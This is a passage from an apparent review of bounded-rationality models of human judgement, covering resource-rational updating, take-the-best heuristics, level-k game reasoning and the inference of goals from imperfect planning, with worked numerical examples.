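In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) assume that a person wants her new belief to be close to the correct posterior but pays a cost for moving away from her prior. They measure both distances with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a unit of distance from the prior costs λ times as much as a unit of distance from the correct answer, the best belief is

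$$q(H) \propto P(E \mid H)^{1/(1+\lambda)}\, P(H)$$

This is Bayes' rule with the evidence given less weight, except at λ = 0, where it is exactly Bayes' rule. At λ = 1, the person takes the square root of the evidence, so odds of 16 to 1 become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

The study compared the formula with published experiments in which people updated their beliefs step by step. In results from eight papers, the average exponent was 0.47 for the evidence and 0.90 for the prior. The theory requires an exponent of exactly 1 for the prior, which is outside the 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91. In the study's own analysis of data from four papers, the exponent was 0.33 for the evidence and 0.95 for the prior, and the interval for the prior just reached 1. So most of the error is in how people use the evidence, but they also seem to underuse their priors slightly.

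The exponent was lower when the evidence was stronger. The theory reproduces this if people can do only a fixed amount of computation, since strong evidence requires a larger change of belief.

This account pulls judgements towards the person's prior, whereas the Bayesian sampler pulls them towards one half. If someone has a prior of 0.9 and no new evidence, their judgement stays at 0.9 under this account but averages 0.79 under the Bayesian sampler. In *Bias in Belief Updating*, Lin, Zhu and Sanborn find that neither the sampler nor simple shortcuts alone fully explain how people update, and they combine the two.

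### Can the right costs explain anything?

Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues also apply their theory to children, whose answers agree with Bayes' rule more often as they get older. Their simulation reproduces this trend by lowering the cost of computation evenly from 1 for preschoolers to 0.1 for adults. But nobody had measured these values, and the researchers would have had reason to choose others if the trend had been different.

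The main objection to resource rationality is that it gives modellers enough freedom to make almost any behaviour look like the best use of limited resources. If a person stops adjusting an estimate 10 points short of the correct answer, a modeller can find a penalty for further adjustment that makes stopping there optimal, and could have done the same for 4 or 20 points. The modeller also chooses which mental operations are available and how much errors matter.

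Lieder and Griffiths answer that resource rationality is a method for turning assumptions about the mind into precise models, and that it is too early to say how resource-rational people are. The modeller specifies the problem, the available operations and the resources each one uses, derives the best procedure, compares its predictions with behaviour, and revises the assumptions if the predictions fail. Evidence about the mind's limits should constrain these revisions. If the constraints are already realistic and people still deviate from the predictions, the modeller may stop revising and conclude that people do not use their resources optimally. This answers the charge that the method can never find people irrational, but the modeller still has to decide when the constraints are realistic enough.

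To test such a model fairly, we have to fix the costs before looking at the behaviour they are meant to explain. In the sampling example, we could estimate the driver's cost per sample at low stakes and use it to predict her judgements at high stakes. If she still judged a true probability of 0.9 to be 0.79, that model would have failed. We could also check the spread of her answers. Five samples with $b$ = 1 and 50 samples with $b$ = 10 give the same average judgements, but for a true probability of 0.5 the standard deviation is 0.16 with five samples and 0.05 with 50.

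Some predictions have already failed. In experiments where people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and earn points for correct answers, researchers can calculate how long a person should watch to earn the most points per second. Holmes and Cohen found that people watch for longer than this. A defender of the theory could explain this by adding a dislike of errors, but would then need to show that this addition predicts something else.

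In *Can resources save rationality?*, Mandelbaum, Won and colleagues raise a harder problem: people sometimes update in the wrong direction. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, although people expect larger objects to weigh more. People may also become more confident in a belief after seeing evidence against it. Becoming more confident can be reasonable if they distrust the source, but otherwise it would require a negative exponent on the evidence in the updating formula. Limits on computation can't produce a negative exponent, because λ cannot be negative and keeping the old belief takes no computation.

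## Simple rules when probabilities are unknown

Most of the models so far compare people's decisions with an answer that someone with unlimited time could calculate. For many decisions, nobody can calculate that answer because nobody knows the probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where we know the odds or can estimate them from a long record, as in roulette, from "uncertainty", where we can't, as in founding a new kind of business. Ellsberg's urn with unknown proportions is a mild case of uncertainty, since everyone knows the ball will be red or green. In harder cases, people can't list the possible outcomes.

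Gigerenzer argues that weighing outcomes by their probabilities is the right standard only under risk. Under uncertainty, a person would have to make the probabilities up, and the option that looks best on made-up numbers may be a poor one. With no correct calculation for a simple rule to replace, ecological rationality judges the rule by how well it works in practice. The psychologist Gary Klein found, for example, that experienced firefighters think of one plan that seems plausible, imagine carrying it out, and change it only if they foresee a problem, without comparing it to other plans.

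People can also use their surroundings to roughly estimate unknown probabilities. If competition keeps bets roughly fair, a $2 ticket for a $100 prize has about a 2% chance of winning. Pleskac and Hertwig proposed that people use this link between large prizes and low chances of winning when they don't know the probabilities. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, report later experiments in which the link influenced choices even when the probabilities were available.

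### Take-the-best

The best-known rule of this kind is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same as in Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Volz and Gigerenzer, 2012) illustrates it with the question of whether Milan or Modena has more inhabitants. A person who has heard of only one of the cities can simply guess that one. If she has heard of both, she needs cues, which are facts that tend to go with a large population. The validity of a cue is

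$$v = \frac{R}{R+W}$$

where $R$ is the number of pairs of cities in which the cue points to the larger one and $W$ the number in which it points to the smaller one. Pairs in which the cue favours neither city don't count. Suppose that being a regional capital has a validity of 0.9, having a team in the top football league 0.8, and having a university 0.7. She then proceeds as follows:

1. She goes through the cues in order of validity, so she starts with regional capitals.
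2. She stops at the first cue that distinguishes the cities. Milan is a regional capital and Modena is not, so she stops at once.
3. She decides that the city with the cue, Milan, is larger.

If both had been capitals, she would have gone on to the football cue. Once she stops, her answer stays the same even if every remaining cue favours Modena. A related rule, tallying, counts the cues in favour of each city and ignores how good each cue is.

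Neither rule requires a belief state. The validities are success rates, but take-the-best uses them only to order the cues. It gives a single definite answer, so modellers have to add an error rate to fit people's actual choices, as with prospect theory.

### The contest with regression

The obvious alternative to simple rules is multiple regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of all the cues, using the weights that best fit the known cases. These weights account for overlap between cues, such as a house's number of bedrooms and its floor area.

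In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with regression on 20 data sets, covering subjects from house prices to how long mammals sleep. They used cross-validation, fitting each method to some of the cases and testing it on the rest. On the fitted cases, regression got 77% of the comparisons right and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%, although take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per comparison and regression 7.7. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that take-the-best also did better than more sophisticated methods at comparing the sizes of cities, and nearly always did so when there were few cities to learn from.

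The amount of data affects which method predicts better. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), reanalysed the house prices, which cover ten cues for 22 houses and allow 231 comparisons between pairs of houses. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after learning from 20 comparisons, but regression predicted better after 100.

### Why ignoring information can help

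The standard explanation divides a method's expected squared error into three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias here is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

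Suppose the driver of the earlier examples moves to a new town and wants to know how long a certain road takes on average. The true average is 28 minutes, and single trips vary around it with a standard deviation of 8. If she averages her own trips, she has no bias, and her variance after $n$ trips is $64/n$. Alternatively, she can ignore her trips and assume that this road takes 25 minutes, like the typical road in the town. This has no variance but a bias of 3, so the squared error is 9. After four trips, her own average has an expected squared error of 16, and she would do better to ignore it. After 16 trips the error is 4, and ignoring it would be a mistake. (Noise is zero in this example because she is estimating an average and not a single trip.)

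Regression on ten cues is like the first method. It has to estimate ten weights, and with 20 comparisons, chance variation in the sample can change them a lot, especially if the cues overlap. Take-the-best is less sensitive to this variation because it looks at each cue separately. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, conclude that using less information can make people more accurate, and that complex strategies would not help them even if thinking took no time or effort.

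Take-the-best would still do badly if its bias were large, but often it isn't. If the best linear rule gives three cues the weights 4, 2 and 1, the last two can never outweigh the first, so stopping at the first cue that separates the options always gives the same answer as the linear rule. With weights of 3, 2 and 2 they can, but the answers still agree when one option is at least as good as the other on every cue. They also agree when one option has cues 1 and 3 and the other has cues 2 and 3, since the first option is never behind as the cues are added up in order. Şimşek, cited by Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, found such conditions to be very common in 51 real data sets. In the median data set, a rule that decides on one cue did as well as linear regression in about 90% of cases. This agreement depends on checking the cues in order of weight, but take-the-best checks them in order of validity,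 which can differ when cues overlap.

### A middle course

After four trips, the driver can do better than either of her two methods by taking a weighted average, giving 36% weight to her own trips and 64% to the town's 25 minutes. The squared error is then 0.36² × 16 + 0.64² × 9 = 5.8, compared with 16 for her trips alone and 9 for the town's figure alone. In Bayesian terms, the 25 minutes is her prior. Relying only on her trips amounts to having no prior, and ignoring them amounts to having a prior that no evidence could change.

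Parpart and colleagues show that tallying and take-the-best are extreme priors in this sense. For tallying, they start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \theta \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how badly the weighted cues $Xw$ fit the outcomes $y$, and the second penalises large weights. The penalty is equivalent to a bell-curve prior on each weight, centred on zero, which narrows as θ grows. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the person knows which direction each cue points in. As the prior narrows, the weights shrink towards zero and become equal to one another. A comparison depends only on their relative size, so in the limit the method counts cues, which is tallying. To obtain take-the-best, Parpart and colleagues use a different prior that suppresses information about the overlap between cues.

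They then varied the strength of both priors on the 20 data sets from the original contest. A medium strength gave the best predictions on every data set. For tallying, this held whether the method was trained on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. Regression also beat tallying when both were given the direction of each cue, so regression's poor results in the earlier contests probably came partly from getting directions wrong.

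These results count against the claim that ignoring information is itself an advantage. Take-the-best does well with few data because regression gives those data too much weight, and a method that gives them somewhat less weight does better than both. But the study found the best strength by looking at the test results. A person has to choose a strength without seeing the answers, and if she chooses badly she may do worse than with the simple rule. The simulations also don't show what people do. Parpart and colleagues suggest that someone who seems to use take-the-best may be using a more sophisticated method that usually gives the same answers.

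The contests also don't test simple rules under uncertainty in Knight's sense. When a researcher splits one set of houses at random, the new cases resemble the old ones, so there are stable frequencies to learn. There is less evidence from less stable settings. Collins, reviewing the book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, describes an experiment with share portfolios of companies whose names people recognised. Most of the portfolios beat the market, but the experiment covered only one period of rising prices. Katsikopoulos and Canellas (2022), in *Decoding human behavior with big data*, argue that complex algorithms have been less accurate than simple rules at predicting elections and in criminal profiling and bail decisions. One of their examples is a forecast that gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning in 2016. Events with a 29% chance happen often, so that one election is little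 evidence of whether the forecast was bad.

### Which rule will a person use?

Gigerenzer thinks of the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of rules for different surroundings. To make predictions, a modeller has to know which rule a person will pick. If take-the-best fails to predict a choice, tallying may succeed, and with enough rules a modeller can explain almost any choice afterwards. People's choices may not show which rule they used, since take-the-best and tallying often both favour Milan when most cues do.

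Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, found that people were slower with take-the-best than with tallying, and did worse with it under time pressure, even though it needs less information. This is probably because it takes effort to concentrate on one cue and disregard the others. The result reversed when the researchers changed the display to make the relevant cue easier to find.

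Resource rationality offers a more general answer: people should use whichever rule earns the most after a deduction for the effort of thinking. In *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice*, Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths (2017) had a computer work out such rules for a game called Mouselab, in which the player chooses one of several gambles from a table. Each column is a gamble, each row is a possible outcome with a stated probability, and each cell holds what that gamble pays if that outcome occurs. The amounts are hidden until the player clicks on them, so the clicks show which rule she is following.

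Deciding where to click is a sequential decision problem, in which the state is the player's belief state and the actions are to open a cell or to stop and choose. For each gamble $g$, her estimate of its value is

$$\mu_g = \sum_{o\ \text{seen}} p_o v_{o,g} + \sum_{o\ \text{unseen}} p_o \bar v$$

where $p_o$ is the probability of outcome $o$, $v_{o,g}$ the amount in the cell, and $\bar v$ the average amount in all cells. If each click costs λ and she makes $T$ clicks, the best rule maximises the expected value of $\max_g \mu_g - \lambda T$.

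Suppose the amounts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 75 points, one outcome has a probability of 85%, and each click costs 4 points. Opening one cell in the 85% row improves her choice by 25 points on average, so it is worth the fee. If the cell shows 40, that gamble is worth 34 points to her, and she should continue, because opening the same row for another gamble would gain her 12 points on average. If the cell shows 100, the gamble is worth 85 points, and she should stop and take it, because another click would gain her only 2.7 points on average. If the fee were 1 point, she should keep looking even then.

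The computer had discovered this rule, which nobody had described before. Lieder and colleagues call it SAT-TTB because it combines Simon's satisficing (accepting the first satisfactory option) with take-the-best. The computer also rediscovered take-the-best and the strategies of choosing at random and inspecting everything. The researchers then had 200 people play 20 rounds each, with seven gambles and four outcomes, and counted how often they used each of six rules.

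| Rule | Cells opened | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Likeliest outcome, all gambles | 25% |
| SAT-TTB | Likeliest outcome, until one amount is good enough | about 10% |
| Random choice | None | 8% |
| Take-the-best-two | Two likeliest outcomes, all gambles | 6% |
| Weighing everything | All | 4% |
| Satisficing | All outcomes of one gamble at a time, until one is good enough | 2–3% |

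About half of the rounds fitted none of these rules. As the model predicted, people used take-the-best more when one outcome was much likelier than the others, and used simple rules less when more money was at stake. But they adjusted to the stakes far less than the model did. When the top prize rose from 25 cents to $9.99, the model opened 19.6 more cells and people opened 3.4 more. The model never used take-the-best at the higher stakes, while people still used it in 23% of rounds. Clicks were free in this experiment, but the researchers set the model's cost per click at about 3 cents to match the average number of clicks people made, which makes the test less demanding.

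Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, removed that freedom by charging players a stated fee of 0 to 8 points per click. They ran 50 versions of the game with 2,368 people. The computer found another new rule, which is to start like SAT-TTB and then check the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles. People used this rule too, and most changes in their behaviour between versions were in the predicted direction. For example, when the fee rose, they switched from take-the-best to SAT-TTB.

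The model was much worse at predicting what a person would do in a given round. Agreement between people's rules and the model's was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People also earned 57% as many points as the model. Krueger and colleagues attribute 63% of the shortfall to using the wrong rule, and more than half of that to rounds in which people gambled without looking at anything. Another 23% disappears if the effort of each click counts as an extra loss of 2.1 points, but they again chose that figure to match how much people clicked.

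*Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), the published version of the study, concludes that people generally make good use of their limited cognitive resources. That seems generous, because people reached only 61% of the model's performance on a measure that leaves out the fees. Inattention explains some of the gap, since the figure rises to 71% without the 394 people who gambled blindly in more than half of their rounds. In an earlier study with only four versions of the game, Gul, Krueger and colleagues (2018) estimated that people's decisions were about 88% as good as the best possible.

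Mouselab is a game of risk in Knight's sense, because players can see the probabilities on the screen and know the range of payoffs. The computer uses these numbers to work out the best rule, so it can't find the best rule for someone founding a new kind of business, where they are unknown. The founder may use a rule that worked in more familiar situations, but how well it works will depend on how similar the new situation is.

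## Limited steps of reasoning in games and planning

The success of a new business depends partly on how many rivals enter the same market, so each business has to guess how many others will enter. Game theorists usually solve such problems by looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone makes the best choice given what the others do. This requires people to have correct beliefs about one another, which can take many steps of reasoning to reach. In one group of models, people stop after a few steps. In similar models of planning, people look only a few moves ahead when choosing their own actions.

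### Guessing two thirds of the average

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) discusses a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average cannot exceed 100, so nobody should guess more than 67. If nobody guesses more than 67, nobody should guess more than 44, and so on down to 0, which is the only equilibrium. In experiments the average is typically between 20 and 35, so someone who reasons all the way to 0 will usually lose. The average moves towards 0 only if the same group plays repeatedly.

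The level-k model, which dates from the mid-1990s, explains this by giving each player a number of reasoning steps. A level-0 player picks at random, so her guess averages 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.

In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, a player realises that the others differ. The share of players at level $k$ follows a Poisson distribution,

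$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

where τ is the average number of steps. Each level is τ/k times as common as the one below it, so high levels are rare, as we would expect if every further step puts more strain on working memory. A level-$k$ player knows the relative shares of the levels below hers but overlooks everyone at her own level or above.

If τ is 1.5, there are 1.5 times as many level-1 players as level-0 players. A level-2 player therefore believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 27.

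| Level | Share of players | Guess in level-k | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random | random |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 5% | 10 | 23 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, these players' guesses average 33.5, so the winning number is about 22. Each further step of reasoning brings a player's guess closer to that number, but by a smaller amount than the last, which might be a reason to stop early. If the same players followed the level-k model, the winning number would be about 20, and a level-4 player would do worse than a level-2 player because the level-4 player overestimates how many steps the others have taken.

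The distribution over levels represents both the player's uncertainty about an opponent she has never met and the modeller's prior uncertainty about the player's own level. Suppose the player guesses 33. A level-0 player would pick that number about once in 101 games and a level-1 player always would, so by Bayes' rule she is at level 1 with a probability of 99%. This assumes that the model is right and that she didn't pick 33 for some other reason, such as liking the number.

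### How well the hierarchy predicts

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 other games. The median was 1.55, and half the estimates were between 0.98 and 2.21. In the guessing game, τ was 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 1.0 for chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In a variant of the game, the estimate was at least twice as high when the prize was $4 rather than $1. This would make sense if people weigh the benefit of further thought against the effort, but only 14 people played for the higher prize.

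The model can also explain why people sometimes come close to equilibrium without any practice. In one kind of experiment, many players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with limited room. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and nothing otherwise. Players who stay out earn 0.5. The number of entrants usually rises with the size of the market even though the players can't communicate, a result that Daniel Kahneman wrote "looks like magic" to a psychologist.

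Suppose there is room for 30% of the players and τ is 1.5. Half of the level-0 players enter. Level-1 players expect half of the others to enter, so they stay out. Level-2 players think 40% of the others are at level 0 and half of those will enter. They therefore expect only 20% of the others to enter, so they enter. Players at higher levels foresee this and stay out. In total, 36% enter. If there is room for 70%, the same reasoning gives 64%. Real players also enter slightly too often when the market is small and not often enough when it is large.

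The model does worse in a two-person version of the guessing game. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so the model predicts that everyone above level 0 will choose 0, which is 78% of players at τ = 1.5. More people choose 0 than in the three-person game, but far fewer than predicted. Many people apparently fail to notice that the lower number always wins, and the model doesn't account for this.

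### Errors with correct beliefs

In a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, people choose with random error, usually according to the softmax rule, but they know how often the others will make each choice, errors included. In the cognitive hierarchy, by contrast, everyone above level 0 responds perfectly to mistaken beliefs about what the others will do.

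For example, suppose two founders are each thinking of entering a market that can support only one business. A founder who enters alone earns 3, both earn nothing if both enter, and staying out is worth 1. If her rival enters with probability $p$, entering is worth 3(1 − $p$), which is 2 − 3$p$ more than staying out. The founders are in the same position, so in equilibrium each must enter with the probability that she expects of the other:

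$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2-3p)}}$$

At β = 1 the solution is $p = 0.57$. If each founder expects the other to enter 57% of the time, entering is slightly better than staying out, and founders who choose this unreliably then enter 57% of the time. As β grows, $p$ approaches two thirds, which is a Nash equilibrium.

Level-k reasoning gives a different result. A level-1 founder expects her rival to decide by coin toss. Her expected payoff from entering is then 1.5, so she always enters. A level-2 founder expects a level-1 rival, who would enter, so she always stays out. If two level-1 founders meet, both enter and earn nothing, though each thought there was only a 50% chance that the other would enter.

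Quantal response equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy are compatible. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) describes a broader model in which players err at random and underestimate how well others respond to payoffs, with the cognitive hierarchy as a special case. Experiments designed to separate the two approaches found that people's errors depended on the payoffs, as in quantal response equilibrium, and that in some games people also underestimated others. Camerer and colleagues report that adding random errors to the cognitive hierarchy improved its fit only slightly in most of the games they studied.

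### Does a person keep the same level?

If a person's level reflects a lasting ability, a modeller could measure it in one game and use it to predict her choices in another. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) tested this with two families of games. In four "undercutting" games, people's levels were moderately stable. In a set of two-person guessing games, a person's level in one game barely predicted her level in the next, and even the ranking of players changed. Quizzes meant to measure strategic intelligence mostly failed to predict levels in either family.

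The economists also changed a guessing game so that one choice was best whatever the opponent did. Very few people chose it, and behaviour overall hardly changed, so many people were probably not working out a best response. An earlier study of the same guessing games found much better agreement with level-k, but it gave people longer instructions and first tested whether they could calculate best responses. Georganas and colleagues suggest that level-k reasoning is one of several shortcuts, and that the situation determines which one people use. This resembles Gigerenzer's toolbox and makes prediction difficult for the same reason.

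Cooper, Fatas and colleagues, in *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*, found that players' depth of reasoning was inconsistent even between nearly identical games. In one of the games, two players each name a sum between 110 and 200, in steps of 10. Both receive the lower sum, but the player who named it also gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty. Each player has her own figure, either 20 or 80, which sets both her bonus and her penalty, and both players know both figures.

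A level-1 player who expects a random opponent should name 160 or 170 if her own figure is 20, and 110 if it is 80. Her opponent's figure doesn't matter to her, since someone who chooses at random ignores it. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent and tries to name a sum just below that opponent's, so she should respond to her opponent's figure and ignore her own. Researchers can therefore identify a person's level without a statistical model by changing one figure at a time.

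In any one family of such games, only about 20% of people responded consistently as level-1 or level-2 players, and almost nobody kept to one level across three families. Random errors in choice might explain this, so the economists also fitted a model that allows for them. It classified 89% of people as switching between levels. About half of these people switched from game to game, and the rest switched only between families.

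The distribution of levels across the group was much more stable. When the economists fitted their model to four families of games, it predicted the overall pattern of choices in a fifth family well. A modeller can therefore use these models to predict how a group will behave, but has little reason to treat a level as a fixed trait of one person.

A low level may also reflect what a person thinks of her opponents. A game theorist who guesses 22 may have worked out the equilibrium and decided that the others hadn't. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) presents a formal theory that separates cognitive limits from restrictions on beliefs. The 2024 published version of *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models* concludes that changing beliefs about others' depth can't easily explain the inconsistency. It proposes a model based on ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds seen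 in Ellsberg's urn problems.

Researchers can also ask players what they expect the others to do. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) uses beliefs as well as strategies to identify players' levels of reasoning when they play the same game many times. But asking may change how players reason, since Camerer and colleagues found that people sometimes reason further when they have to state their beliefs.

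### Looking ahead in a board game

A board game player has to think about her own later moves as well as her opponent's. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, too many for anyone to search.

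The study's model of a player starts with a quick evaluation of a position $s$:

$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s) + \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i(s)$ counts how often a certain pattern of pieces appears on the board, $w_i$ is the importance the player gives it, and ε is a random error. The model then improves on this evaluation by looking ahead:

1. It evaluates the position after each move the player could make. Suppose the two best moves are worth 2.3 and 1.8.
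2. It follows up the better one by considering the opponent's replies. If these lead to positions worth 5.2, 4.8 and 0.3 to the player, she should expect the opponent to choose the last, so her move is worth only 0.3.
3. The other move, at 1.8, now looks better, so the model examines that one next. It continues in this way until it stops at a random point, and then chooses the move that looks best.

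Two further limits produce human-like mistakes. The model prunes moves that look bad at first sight, which saves effort but can make it miss a winning sequence that begins with an unattractive move. It also simulates lapses of attention by randomly dropping some of the patterns on the board before each search and ignoring them until it has moved. If the drop rate is 20%, it has a one in five chance of overlooking any given pattern, however long it searches. The model has representational noise, lapses of attention and a random stopping point, but it needs no extra noise in the final choice.

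The model, fitted separately to each of 40 people, correctly predicted 41% of their moves in games left out of the fitting. This is far better than chance, because there are usually many empty squares. Removing the search, the evaluation of patterns or the lapses of attention made the predictions worse. The model also loosely predicted how long people took to move and which squares they looked at, which is better evidence than the moves alone that people search in a similar way.

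### What experts do differently

Psychologists have long debated whether expert chess players look further ahead or just recognise good positions more quickly. Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play over five sessions and measured their depth of planning, defined as the length of the line of best moves the model had found when it stopped. Depth grew from roughly five moves in the first session to six in the last, while people overlooked fewer patterns.

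Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 points of this gain and better attention for 46. People did not become better at judging how much each pattern mattered, and the small change in their judgement lowered their rating by about 7 points. Planning depth and attention also improved among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had played at least 100 games. These users became better at judging patterns too, perhaps because they started out worse at it than the people in the laboratory.

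To check whether the model measures planning depth correctly, the researchers gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. As expected, people planned further ahead when they had more time, but they did not play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit. It is not clear why extra time would make people less attentive.

The estimated depth of four to six moves is probably too high, since it is more than people report and more than earlier studies found. The model often keeps searching after its decision has settled, whereas people stop more sensibly. A version that stops once further search is unlikely to change the decision gives lower estimates, but choices alone can't show how soon people stop. The increase in depth with practice is better established than the depth itself, because it appeared under a range of stopping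 rules.

The results do not rule out pattern recognition as a cause. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to evaluate positions. If they recognise these patterns faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead.

### Inferring how much someone computed

The softmax rule doesn't account for how hard the better option is to find. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) give the example of someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one. She goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find, but settles for the blue one in a more confusing maze, even though the route to the orange star is no longer than before. Her preferences haven't changed, so the softmax rule would predict the same behaviour in both mazes.

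Their solution is to treat the amount of computation as an unknown and infer it together with the person's goals. In the model, a person draws a budget of $n$ steps for each decision and acts on whatever her calculation has produced by then. The probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_n p(n)\, \pi_n(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_n$ describes what someone with these goals would do after $n$ steps, and $p(n)$ is how often she uses that budget. Suppose a certain trap in chess catches 90% of players who look one move ahead and 10% of those who look five moves ahead. If a woman falls for such traps 74% of the time, the modeller can infer that she looks only one move ahead in 80% of cases, since 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%.

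If the calculation can be interrupted at any point and still give an answer, the modeller can try every possible budget by running it once, up to the largest budget, and noting the answer after each step.

The method almost perfectly recovered the budgets of simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze. It predicted 44% of their actions, compared with 20% for the softmax model. Because these agents followed exactly the procedure that the method assumes, the result shows only that budgets can be identified when the rest of the model is right.

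The second test used almost 47,000 rounds of a game in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one of them to a listener. If two of the colours are shades of purple, a speaker who thinks about how the listener will interpret "purple" may call the bluer one "blue" instead. The budget is the number of times the speaker and listener reason about each other, much like a level in level-k. According to the fitted model, the least successful players always spoke literally, while better players sometimes took the listener's view into account. But budgets did not predict which colour the speaker meant any better than a softmax parameter did. With players grouped by skill, accuracy was 84.0% with budgets and 83.9% with the softmax parameter. With rounds grouped by difficulty, budgets did slightly worse.

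The third test was on chess games between people. A model that imitated human moves without search predicted 42.1% of moves. Adding a search with inferred budgets raised this to 44.2%, but the best existing method, which instead varies how far a player trusts her first impressions, reached 43.8%. The inferred budgets increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as one would hope. Jacob and colleagues' model therefore describes players more informatively, but its gain in accuracy for real people is small.

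### Goals behind failed plans

An observer who assumes that people plan well, apart from random slips, can easily misread their failures. For example, the observer might conclude that someone who locked herself out of her house wanted to be locked out. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models a person as someone who plans a little, acts, and then plans again.

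Each time she plans, she draws a random search budget, the number of situations she will consider before stopping. With the study's standard settings, it is as if she had a 5% chance of wanting to give up after each situation and stopped the second time this happened. She considers 38 situations on average, but fewer than 20 about 28% of the time. She then carries out the partial plan that leads to the most promising situation she has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Her search is also noisy, so she doesn't always explore the most promising option first.

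The main test was a puzzle in which a player walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. Suppose a player uses her only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and gets stuck, because she needed to collect more keys first. If noticing the problem requires considering 20 situations, a player who wants the red gem makes this mistake 28% of the time. Suppose a player who wants either of the other gems would open that door only 1% of the time. If all three gems were equally likely at first, the probability that she wants the red one is now 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 93%.

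An observer who assumes complete planning with softmax errors instead takes the move as evidence that the player wants something other than the red gem, because with a complete plan she would have known that opening the door puts that gem out of reach.

A computer can't consider every possible plan, so it keeps a limited number of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After each move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move, and it extends a plan only when the player has reached the end of it. Because the model assumes that people make short plans, the computer does much less computation than it would if it solved the whole maze for every goal.

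In a pilot study, eight people watched ten such attempts and judged which gem the player wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the model's and 0.51 with the softmax model's. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, repeated the comparison with more people and added two other kinds of mistake, slipping while carrying out a good plan and temporarily confusing the goal with a similar one. In their second task, for example, a player who wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks first builds "paer". Human observers recognised the intended word at once, but the softmax model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

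The full model correlated with human judgements at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words, higher than any simpler version. The softmax model did slightly better than the full model when the only mistakes were slips in the maze, and it also did well when a planning mistake in the word task took just a move or two to correct. A random search budget therefore helps the model most when a mistake has lasting consequences.

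These correlations measure how well the model matches people's interpretation of mistakes that the researchers had designed or simulated. People might share a mistaken theory of how others plan, so a close match doesn't show that the model is right about how people plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method on real attempts by five people. Three quarters of the way through an attempt, it had identified the right gem out of three in 79% of cases and the right word out of five in 73%. Both results are well above chance, but five people are too few to show how well the method would work for people in general.

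## Limited attention and memory

A driver can plan many moves ahead and still make a bad decision because she overlooked a patch of ice or forgot a road closure she heard about that morning. Some models explain bad actions this way, as the result of good planning with incomplete information about the situation.

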